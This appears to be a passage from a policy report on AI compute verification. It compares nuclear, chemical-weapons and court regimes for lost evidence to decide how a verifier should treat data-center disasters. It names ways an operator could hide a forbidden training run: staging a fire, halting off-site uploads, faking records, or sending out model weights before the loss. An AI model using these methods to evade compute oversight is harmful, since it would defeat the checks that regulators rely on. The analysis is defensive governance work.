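The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. Until then, inspectors had tracked the fuel in those cores as 1,496 separate assemblies, long bundles of rods that they could count. Afterwards, much of that fuel was mixed with steel and concrete debris in buildings too radioactive to enter. The inspectors also lost the cameras and seals that would have shown whether anyone had moved fuel in the meantime.

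The IAEA and Japan dealt with the reachable and unreachable fuel separately. Inspectors rechecked the fuel at the two least damaged reactors and in the plant's shared storage pool. By the end of 2014, workers had moved the 1,535 assemblies stored at reactor 4 to safer places, which made them accessible again. Instead of counting the fuel in the three melted cores, a joint task force planned to use cameras and radiation monitors to detect any attempt to remove it, and to let inspectors visit at short notice.

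The substitute establishes less than the original accounts did. It can show that nobody is carrying the debris away, but not how many kilograms of plutonium the debris contains. Together with inspections elsewhere in Japan and the country's wider cooperation, that was enough for the IAEA to keep concluding in its yearly statements that Japan's nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Radiation also made the melted fuel very difficult to steal. The plant's owner retrieved its first sample of debris only in November 2024, and the sample weighed less than a gram.

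An AI verifier could do something similar with a burned data hall. If the building is unsafe, cameras and guards at the exits can make sure that no drives or accelerators leave before somebody has examined them. The cameras at Fukushima were useful because the inspectors cared about the fuel itself, but guarding a data hall can't recover usage records that the fire destroyed.

### Iran: how the inspectors lost track of the uranium

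On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The attacks affected seven facilities that had contained declared nuclear material. The IAEA stopped inspections and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

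The agency then lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record showing where an item is and that nobody has tampered with it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report dated 3 September, describes two letters from the first day of the bombing. Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved. Without a declaration, the inspectors could not know whether a container was under rubble, in a different building or destroyed.

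The inspectors did have a good baseline. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the other 8 from operating records. Uranium for weapons is typically enriched to about 90 percent. By an IAEA yardstick cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Because highly enriched uranium is so close to weapons material, the agency aims to detect a diversion within a month. By November 2026, it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

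Iran and the agency have disagreed about the special report. In August 2025 Iran offered to report on the damaged sites within a month of concluding a new arrangement with the agency. The two sides would then negotiate further cooperation. Grossi answered that the existing agreement already required a report and that nobody could suspend it. The two sides compromised in Cairo on 9 September, when Iran agreed to report "at the earliest possible time." The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025) notes that the report had still not arrived. On 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

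### Is the bombing a good excuse?

In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." Its case is stronger than that of a data-center operator whose building has burned down, because the people who destroyed Iran's sites could attack again, and a report on the location of the uranium might help them find it. The United States and Israel did attack again on 28 February, including at some nuclear sites.

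The IAEA accepts part of this argument. It has called the situation unprecedented and offered to discuss inspection methods that take account of Iran's security concerns. For the new Isfahan plant, it offered to examine the design documents in Tehran instead of at the site. Some member states take a similar position. In *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2025), Japan acknowledged the difficulties at the bombed facilities but still urged Iran to send the special report without delay. A state that cannot let inspectors into a collapsed tunnel may still be able to report what it knows about the contents.

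The excuse is weakest for the 13 declared facilities that the agency lists as unaffected by the June 2025 attacks. Inspectors visited several of them that autumn, but in the period covered by the June 2026 report they got into only the Bushehr power plant. The destruction of seven facilities cannot explain missing information about the others, just as a fire that reaches 2,000 accelerators cannot explain missing logs for another 8,000. The threat of further attacks might explain some of the missing information, but that is a separate claim, and the agency could discuss precautions for each site.

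Inspectors have used satellite pictures to work out where to look, but could not tell from them what they would find. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The vehicles might have been there for repairs, for security or to move the uranium. The agency did not choose among these explanations, but described the traffic to Iran and asked for access to check the material.

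The latest quarterly report, dated 13 November 2026, is more worried in tone but similar in substance. Inspectors had been to Bushehr in September and nowhere else, and the agency was still "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi now proposed gradual steps toward the inspectors' return. The report also focused on the enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the Isfahan tunnels. The IAEA had never inspected the plant, so it had no baseline for it.

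The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It had found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell. That finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain for years, rather than the uranium that was later bombed. Iran's foreign ministry argued that the alleged non-compliance came from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks led to the later dispute over access, but they cannot have caused the earlier failure. A verifier of AI rules should likewise record, before any disaster, which questions an operator has left unanswered. Otherwise the operator could later blame a fire for its failure to answer them.

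The referral may have little effect. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Security Council.

### Two chlorine cylinders in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with a smaller loss that more closely resembles a possible staged disaster. On 7 April 2018, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma. Investigators found two yellow industrial cylinders that had probably held the chlorine used in the attack. Syria kept the cylinders, and OPCW inspectors examined them there.

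On 9 July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an attack on a military site on 8 June had destroyed both cylinders. According to the OPCW's monthly reports to its member states, inspectors had last examined the cylinders at a different site, about 60 kilometers from the one attacked. The OPCW had told Syria not to open, move or alter them without its written consent. Syria had not asked for consent, and the OPCW learned of the move only when Syria reported the destruction.

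The OPCW asked for all of Syria's information about the move and for whatever was left of the cylinders. Industrial chlorine cylinders are made of heavy steel, so even a direct hit should leave pieces that an expert could compare with earlier photographs. Syria did not supply what the OPCW had asked for, and month after month the reports listed the "unauthorised movement" as an open matter.

With that wording, the OPCW recorded a breach that happened before any bomb fell and would have been a breach even if the cylinders had survived. It did not have to accuse Syria of inventing the attack or of putting the cylinders in its path, neither of which it could prove. Suppose a verifier has sealed a set of drives at the example cluster and told the operator to leave them where they are, but the operator moves them to a warehouse that then burns down. The verifier can record the move as a violation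 the same day, even if it never finds out how the fire started.

The loss could have done more damage to the Douma investigation, but inspectors had measured, photographed and sampled the cylinders and their surroundings years earlier. That evidence allowed an OPCW team to conclude in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected the finding. After the loss, the team could not run new tests to answer new objections.

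### When a flooded computer room excuses a litigant

Courts in the United States often deal with lost data, because each side in a civil lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but did not. Under the rule, a court asks a series of questions, and each answer determines whether it goes on to the next.

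1. Did the party have a duty to keep the information because it was in a lawsuit or could see one coming?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

If the answer to any of the first three is no, the rule provides for no measures. The drafting committee explained in a note that reasonable steps do not have to be perfect, and that events outside a party's control, such as a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malware attack, can destroy data the party has properly preserved. But the committee added that a court may need to consider how far the party knew of such risks and protected against them. The Lille court made a similar distinction when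 it rejected OVH's force majeure defense over the lost backups.

If a party lost data because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. It might let both sides tell the jury about the missing data, or bar the party that lost it from using some of its own evidence. The second measure would suit a case in which an operator lost most of its usage records but produced a few days of harmless ones.

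A court may impose the harshest measures only if it finds that the party acted with intent to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the lost data was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the party. Some courts had previously allowed the presumption when the party was only negligent. The committee rejected this, reasoning that somebody who destroys evidence on purpose probably expects it to be damaging, while data lost through carelessness could have helped either side.

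Suppose the example cluster keeps its usage records in a basement, and a flood destroys a month of them during a lawsuit about its training runs. If the basement had never flooded and a second copy elsewhere had failed at the same time for an unrelated reason, a court would probably order nothing. If the basement had flooded twice before and the operator had made no second copy, the court could find that the operator had not taken reasonable steps, and could try to repair the harm. If messages showed that a manager had moved the records into the basement when heavy rain was forecast, hoping to lose them, the court could presume that the lost records would have revealed a forbidden run.

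Rule 37(e), as worded, applies only when information is lost. If someone burns the servers to destroy evidence but the other side finds a full copy elsewhere, the rule does not apply. That makes sense in a lawsuit, where the aim is a fair trial and the trial can go ahead. But a verifier with a complete off-site copy would still want to know that an operator had tried to destroy the original.

Intent is also hard to prove. An operator that carefully stages a flood and leaves no messages behind might face only the milder measures. The drafters accepted that risk to protect honest parties from losing a case over an accident. Most lawsuits are over money, however, and a verifier might weigh the risk differently if the lost records could conceal a dangerous model.

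### The regimes compared

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons, as applied to the Syrian cylinders | US civil courts, Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Special report without delay, even if a loss is only possible | Consent needed before any move; Syria reported the loss a month later | No fixed deadline; the loss usually emerges when the other side asks for the data |
| Burden of proof | The agency must be able to verify that there was no diversion and need not prove one | The state must account for the items; blaming it for a chemical attack takes reasonable grounds | The judge decides who must show harm; the harshest measures require proof of intent |
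| Access afterwards | Special inspection, with the state's agreement | Request for information and remains | Court orders, including orders to third parties |
| Consequences | No assurance given; possible report to the Security Council | Open item in regular reports to member states | Nothing, repair of the harm, or a presumption against the party |

Under all of these regimes, a real disaster can excuse a party for losing something, but not for withholding what it still knows or ceasing to answer questions. The regimes differ most in what happens while the facts remain unclear. A judge has to end the case, so the rule specifies what to presume and when. The IAEA can report for years that it cannot reach a conclusion. This is fair to a state that may have done nothing wrong, but it gives a state that has cheated as much time as it needs. In 17 months, the example cluster could complete about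 17 training runs of 10^25 operations.

Courts and arms inspectors also differ in how they can enforce access. A US court can order a company to hand over its files and fine it if it refuses. The IAEA and the OPCW depend on governments, and the most they can do is refer a case to other governments. Baker points out that inspections of suspect sites are much more frequent in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. The political barrier to each inspection is much lower there. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and in 2021 it stopped applying it even provisionally. Inspectors can invoke a right of access more easily after a disaster if they already use it regularly.

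### Uranium can be weighed again

The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails because nuclear inspectors can still measure the material when they return. If Iran let them in tomorrow, they could weigh the uranium, take samples and compare the result with the June 2025 figure of 440.9 kilograms. If they found only 400 kilograms, they would know that 40.9 were missing and could look for the rest in the rubble. If they found all of it, with the enrichment unchanged, the 17-month gap would matter much less, because uranium still in the store has not been used in a bomb.

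A past computation leaves no material that inspectors can weigh, as they can with uranium. If a verifier regains access to the example cluster after a month without records, it can count 10,000 accelerators, but the count will be the same whether they spent the month on weather forecasts, on a forbidden training run or switched off. An accelerator is more like a reactor than like uranium, but even a reactor leaves spent fuel whose composition depends on how the operator ran it. A chip's memory holds only recent work, and its operator can overwrite it.

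A model trained in a forbidden run is also easier to hide than diverted uranium. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Copying a model also leaves no shortfall for inspectors to detect, as removing uranium from a store would. Inspectors might find the model by searching the site after the disaster, but failing to find it would prove very little.

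The Fukushima solution therefore works only partly for AI chips. Inspectors can preserve the wreckage for examination by watching the exits, but they cannot stop a model that was sent out over the network before the fire. New sensors can show what the surviving accelerators do from now on, but they cannot recover the lost usage history. To fill some of that gap, the verifier needs records made at the time, such as meter readings or customers' job logs, and some holders delete these within months. An AI verifier that spends those months negotiating access may find nothing left to check, whereas the IAEA can still get a useful answer from a late inspection.

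An operator can copy its records, but Iran could not have copied its 440.9 kilograms of uranium, nor Syria the Douma chlorine cylinders. The example cluster could have sent its activity logs to another city every hour. An operator that loses its only copy in a fire therefore has more to explain than a state whose uranium is under a collapsed mountain, even if neither caused the disaster.

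## How should a verifier weigh a disaster, and what should it do next?

When a data hall burns down, the verifier has to judge how likely the operator is to have staged the fire, usually long before investigators find a cause. A simple probability calculation helps, but its result depends heavily on how often operators with something to hide would stage a disaster, which nobody knows. The verifier also needs a rule for how to treat the missing records and a plan for the first hours, when evidence is easiest to save.

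### How likely is a staged disaster?

A verifier that watches 500 data centers for ten years covers 5,000 site-years. If accidents cause one total loss per 10,000 site-years, the verifier should expect 0.5 accidental losses in that time, with a 39 percent chance of at least one. All inputs in this example are illustrative. The assumed loss rate is at the low end of the earlier estimate for major fires and about five times the minimum for total losses.

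If we also assume that 1 percent of the sites hide a violation, and that 1 percent of those guilty sites stage a disaster in any given year, the five guilty sites would stage an expected 0.5 disasters in ten years. This equals the expected number of accidents, so any given disaster would be as likely staged as accidental. If only 0.1 percent of guilty sites stage a disaster each year, the expected number of staged disasters falls to 0.05. The chance that a given disaster was staged is then 0.05 out of 0.55, or about 9 percent.

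The verifier can update these figures with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another:

odds of staging after the evidence = odds of staging before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators trace the fire to a battery fault that had appeared in maintenance logs for months, and this finding is ten times more likely after an accident than after a staged disaster. The likelihood ratio for staging is then one tenth, so the odds of staging fall by a factor of ten. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 10, and the chance of staging falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Odds of 1 to 10 become 1 to 100, and the chance falls from about 9 percent to about 1 percent.

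Investigators often can't find such a clear fault after a total loss. If they could identify one in 25 percent of accidents and 2.5 percent of staged disasters, they would fail to in 75 percent and 97.5 percent, respectively. Their failure would raise the odds of staging by a factor of only 1.3, so an undetermined cause should hardly change the verifier's opinion.

Proof of arson would make staging much more likely, but people also set fires for money, revenge or sabotage. If such fires make up 5 percent of the disasters that have nothing to do with usage records, they happen 5 times per million site-years, compared with 10 times for staged disasters at the lower staging rate. Proof of arson would then raise the chance of staging from 9 percent to 67 percent.

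A real accident can also happen to destroy the records of a violation. Accidents are equally likely at guilty and innocent sites, so 1 percent of them would happen at guilty sites. With the lower staging rate and the battery evidence, the chance that the fire was staged is about 1 percent, and the chance that it was an accident at a guilty site is also about 1 percent. A verifier that closed the case after learning that the fire was accidental would overlook about half of the risk that the site was guilty.

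### How much does timing add?

An accident that is equally likely on any day has an 8.2 percent chance of falling in the 30 days before a yearly inspection. If every staged disaster fell in those 30 days, that timing would be about 12 times as likely for a staged disaster as for an accident, which is the upper limit. At the lower staging rate, a ratio of 12 would raise the chance that the disaster was staged from 9 percent to 55 percent. If only half of staged disasters fell in those 30 days, the ratio would be about six.

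Honest operators may also have more accidents just before an inspection, for example because they rush electrical repairs to get the site ready. If that doubled the risk of fire during the month, the ratio could not exceed 6.6. The limit also falls if several dates would have looked suspicious. With four such dates a year, each with its own 30-day window, it is about three. The verifier should therefore list these dates before any disaster, so that nobody can search the calendar for a coincidence afterwards. If the operator could not have known the inspection date, the timing is not evidence against them.

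### The staging rate nobody knows

The table keeps the other inputs fixed and changes only the share of guilty sites that stage a disaster.

| Guilty sites that stage a disaster each year | Chance of staging with no other evidence | With evidence ten times likelier under an accident | With a disaster in the month before inspection, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 55% |
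| 1% | 50% | 9% | 92% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% | 99% |

Past fires cannot show which row is right, because the operators had no AI verifier to deceive, and new evidence would accumulate too slowly to settle the question. In the example, a staging rate of 1 percent doubles the expected number of disasters in ten years from 0.5 to 1. The chance of seeing none falls only from 61 percent to 37 percent, so a decade without a disaster would be unsurprising either way.

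The verifier's own rule would also change the rate. Operators have more reason to stage a disaster if a fire excuses missing records, and less if it brings a penalty, so a rate measured under one rule would not hold under another.

Universities and journals face a similar problem when they try to detect forbidden uses of AI. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a framework for academic publishing, notes that a detector's score means little without an assumption about how common violations are. It adds that institutions differ in how much they fear false accusations compared with missed violations.

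Because of that second point, the verifier can decide what to do without knowing the rate. If a false finding of guilt does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the verifier should find an operator guilty only when the chance of guilt is above 90 percent. Extra inspections do far less harm. If they do a fiftieth of the harm they would reliably prevent, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 2 percent. The verifier should therefore inspect further without declaring the operator guilty, whether it puts the chance at 9 percent or 50 percent.

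### Which other signs should count?

Most signs that make a disaster look staged also appear in genuine disasters. The middle column of this table draws mainly on the fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon and on ordinary insurance practice, while the right-hand column is inferred.

| Sign | How it happens in honest disasters | When it should count against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Only some records are missing | The fire reached one room, or servers deleted old logs when they restarted | Neither fire, smoke nor water could have reached the missing records |
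| No off-site copy | The operator kept its backups beside the originals | A rule required copies, and the uploads stopped before the disaster |
| Late notice | Staff needed weeks to learn what they had lost | The operator knew about the disaster and missed a fixed deadline |
| Refused access | The building was unsafe, or security rules kept outsiders away | The operator also refused safe alternatives, such as photographs or a visit to undamaged rooms |
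| Disposal of surviving equipment | Workers cleared wreckage, or the operator shredded drives to protect customers | The operator had already received an order to keep everything |

A missing off-site copy is weak evidence by itself, because careless operators lack one too, as in Daejeon. Uploads that stop shortly before a disaster are stronger evidence. If an operator's uploads fail a total of three days a year, an unrelated accident has a 0.8 percent chance of falling on one of those days. An operator that wants a fire to erase a month of work, however, has to stop uploading first. The likelihood ratio favoring deliberate destruction over an accident could therefore be as high as 120.

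The ratio would be much lower if the same event sometimes broke the connection and later caused the disaster, as when a flood cuts a cable before reaching the servers. If that happened in 10 percent of accidents, the ratio would be at most about nine. A careful violator could also avoid the sign by uploading false records on schedule.

Signs such as late reporting are better evidence of staging when operators have clear duties. Suppose that, without any deadline, 30 percent of honest operators and 60 percent of dishonest ones report a disaster late. A late report would then double the odds that the disaster was staged. If a well-known deadline cut those shares to 5 percent and 50 percent, a late report would multiply the odds by ten.

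The verifier should multiply the ratios for the signs it finds only if the signs are unrelated. Three unrelated signs with a ratio of three each would raise the odds 27-fold. But if a cautious lawyer told the operator to delay its notice, refuse visitors and answer no questions, those three signs would share one cause, and together they might justify a ratio of only three.

False explanations can also contradict other records. Baker writes that Syria told nuclear inspectors some material was for shielded radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran once denied any activity at a site where satellite images showed some. Baker takes such failures, and refusals to answer, as a sign that credible cover stories can be hard to invent. This evidence leaves out the cover stories that worked, which nobody can count, but it is still a good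 reason to ask for a detailed account early.

### Should the rule excuse the loss or presume a violation?

A verifier might excuse the loss of records because few operators would stage a disaster to hide one training run. Burning the example cluster would destroy about $300 million of equipment and attract police and insurers. A false accusation would also be unfair, and one against a state could wreck a treaty. Excusing the loss is clearly reasonable when off-site copies have kept the gap in the records too short to matter. For longer gaps, though, excusing it gives violators a reason to stage disasters. If that raised the staging rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance that a given disaster was staged would rise from 9 to 50 percent, and the verifier could no longer assume that most disasters were genuine.

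A rule that presumes a violation removes the reward for staging a disaster. It is quick to apply and puts the burden on the operator, which chose where to keep its records and could have copied them cheaply. But the better the rule deters staging, the larger the share of punished operators who are innocent. If it deterred all staging, 99 percent of the remaining disasters would hit sites with no violation. The rule would also reward sabotage, because a rival could destroy a data hall and the verifier would then punish the victim.

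A third option is for the verifier to record the period as unverified, without finding the operator at fault, and to require extra checks. This follows from Scher and Thiergart's chip-hour accounting, although applying their method to disasters is an inference. The lost month would stay on the operator's account, like an expense without a receipt on a company's books. The verifier would not have to claim to know what happened, and the operator could reduce the number of unverified chip-hours with meter readings or customers' invoices.

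A guilty operator might accept a few months of inspections in exchange for hiding a large training run. The extra checks must therefore be able to find the resulting model or the people who trained it, and repeated gaps in the records must count for more than a single gap. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter anyone from using several ambiguous incidents to carry out one serious violation.

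A verifier should treat even repeated disasters carefully, because they can be accidental. At the example's accident rate, an operator with ten sites has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of two or more accidental total losses in ten years. If the 500 sites belonged to 50 such operators, the chance that at least one operator would have two or more such losses is about 1 in 400. The chance would be higher if an operator had installed the same faulty batteries at all its sites.

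Recording the period as unverified is the best general rule of the three, because it doesn't benefit an operator who destroys records or punish one who loses them by accident. The verifier could still excuse gaps too short to hide a violation, and penalize breaches it can prove, such as a failure to make required copies. How short a gap must be depends on the compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. The example cluster could perform that many in 2.9 days, but would need 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25.

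### The first day: notice and a freeze

The operator should report the disaster before it knows what it has lost. Nuclear safeguards require states to report a possible loss without delay. A 24-hour limit would be reasonable for data centers, though the number is an inference. The first notice only needs to give the time, the affected rooms, the last successful upload and the person in charge of the site. The operator can send a list of missing records later, with corrections as staff learn more.

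Inspectors should arrive just as quickly. The draft agreement would require a country to admit them within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and check people and vehicles as they left. But each inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's council, so either could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states cannot refuse a challenge inspection, yet *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no state has ever used its right to request one. A rule that sent inspectors after every large loss of records would avoid the need for an accusation, although neither source proposes it.

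Once there, the inspectors should make sure that nothing leaves or changes without a record. The draft treaty counts broken accelerators as working until somebody certifies their destruction, and it forbids anyone to destroy, salvage or resell them without oversight. Extending these rules to drives and log servers is an inference, but an important one, because the missing records would be on the drives.

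Urgent safety work may still disturb the scene. The draft treaty allows emergency transfers of chips if the country gives notice as soon as practicable and the treaty body checks the transfer afterwards. Photographs and removal lists would allow a similar check at a burned data center.

The freeze should also cover machines that survived. Nobody should restart a server before a technician has copied its drives, since an automatic routine may delete old logs, as one did to a customer's backup in Strasbourg. The verifier can release each server once its drives are copied, starting with those that hospitals or other essential services depend on. An honest operator could then resume work in stages instead of waiting for the investigation to end.

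Inspectors also need to check the list of destroyed accelerators. Baker suggests choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the matching chips. If an operator reports 2,000 destroyed but moved 500 of them elsewhere before the fire, a random sample of ten has a 94 percent chance of including at least one of the 500. If a chip is missing, inspectors would know where to look harder, though its absence would not prove deception, because the fire may have left nothing recognizable.

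### The first month: experts, questions and outside evidence

The experts should have no stake in the answer. The draft treaty would let both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection approve the inspectors from lists agreed in advance. They could choose a fire investigator and a data-recovery specialist the same way within days of a disaster. The investigator would look for the cause of the fire, and the specialist would examine the drives to find out which records survived. They should report separately so that a convincing account of the fire isn't mistaken for evidence about which records survived.

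While the experts work, the operator should answer written questions. In a dispute under the draft treaty, a country would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days may not be enough to explain a fire, but it is enough to say where the records were, who could delete them and when a copy last left the building. The verifier should let the operator correct honest mistakes in its answers, but should keep every version.

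Without waiting for the experts' conclusions, the verifier should ask the electricity company, network providers, customers and the insurer to preserve any evidence they have, starting with whoever deletes records soonest. Asking them to preserve data doesn't reveal any secrets, so the parties can negotiate access later.

Staff and contractors may know more than any of these records show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview people who work at a site. An employer might punish those who speak, so Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier. If all visits are the same length, the employer cannot tell who reported something. After a disaster, these visits should begin before contractors move on to other jobs.

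Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards can also attract false accusations, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that can be independently confirmed.

### The operator's other sites

The burned hall may hold less evidence than the operator's other data centers. Inspectors at those other sites might find a forgotten copy of the records, accelerators listed as destroyed, or a model the operator cannot account for. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier respond to an ambiguous finding with a focused investigation, temporarily sampling more chips, workloads or employees. They see the added burden as an incentive for operators to avoid ambiguity.

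The verifier could also look at what the operator does next. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities as a possible check. If an operator released a much better model a few months after a fire and could not show how it had trained it, the verifier would have reason to re-examine the unverified month. But a better algorithm could explain the same gain, and a cautious violator could keep its model private.

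Stricter measures may be necessary if the operator still has enough accelerators for a violation and the verifier cannot tell how it is using them. The draft treaty would require operators to switch off hardware in that situation. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors can confirm a shutdown from a site's power draw if they also know about its on-site generators. But a shutdown is expensive, and the operator may have done nothing wrong. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 10,000 idle accelerators would cost the operator $480,000 a day in lost revenue.

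A milder measure would let the operator keep serving customers while blocking large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing accelerators into small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones outside it. The slow connections are usually enough for answering users' text requests, but too slow for the groups to train a large model together. At the example cluster's speed per chip, one group working alone would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations. Inspectors could check the cabling and watch it with cameras, without seeing the operator's code. The method might hamper services that handle images or video, and Scher and Thiergart warn that new ways of training across slow connections could defeat it.

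### A dated decision that the verifier can reopen

On the first day, the verifier should commit to a date for its decision, because fire investigations can last for years. Ninety days would be reasonable, since it leaves time to collect meter readings and examine drives, and lets an honest operator know when the uncertainty will ease. This deadline is also an inference.

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* recommends that a report on a suspected violation state its prior assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. A verifier could explain its decision about a disaster in the same way. For example, it might put the chance that the disaster was staged at 1 to 9 percent, depending on the assumed staging rate, and explain that the experts had found a battery fault but could not examine the log store.

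The decision should also state how much chip usage remains unaccounted for. If invoices and job logs confirm 5.0 million of the example cluster's 7.2 million chip-hours for the lost month, the other 2.2 million could have produced at most 3.2×10^24 operations. That is too few for a run at the European threshold, so a verifier applying that threshold could close the matter. A run above the draft treaty's lower limit would still be possible, so a verifier applying that limit would have to record the month as unverified and continue the extra checks.

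Those checks should end on a fixed date, perhaps after a year, unless the verifier gives new reasons to extend them. Otherwise, an operator that had an accident would remain under suspicion indefinitely. The verifier should still revise its finding if new evidence emerges for or against the operator. A "destroyed" accelerator might turn up in another country, or a former employee might describe a hidden training run. A customer might also find a copy of the missing logs, and if it matched the hashes the verifier already held, the verifier could change the month from unverified to verified.
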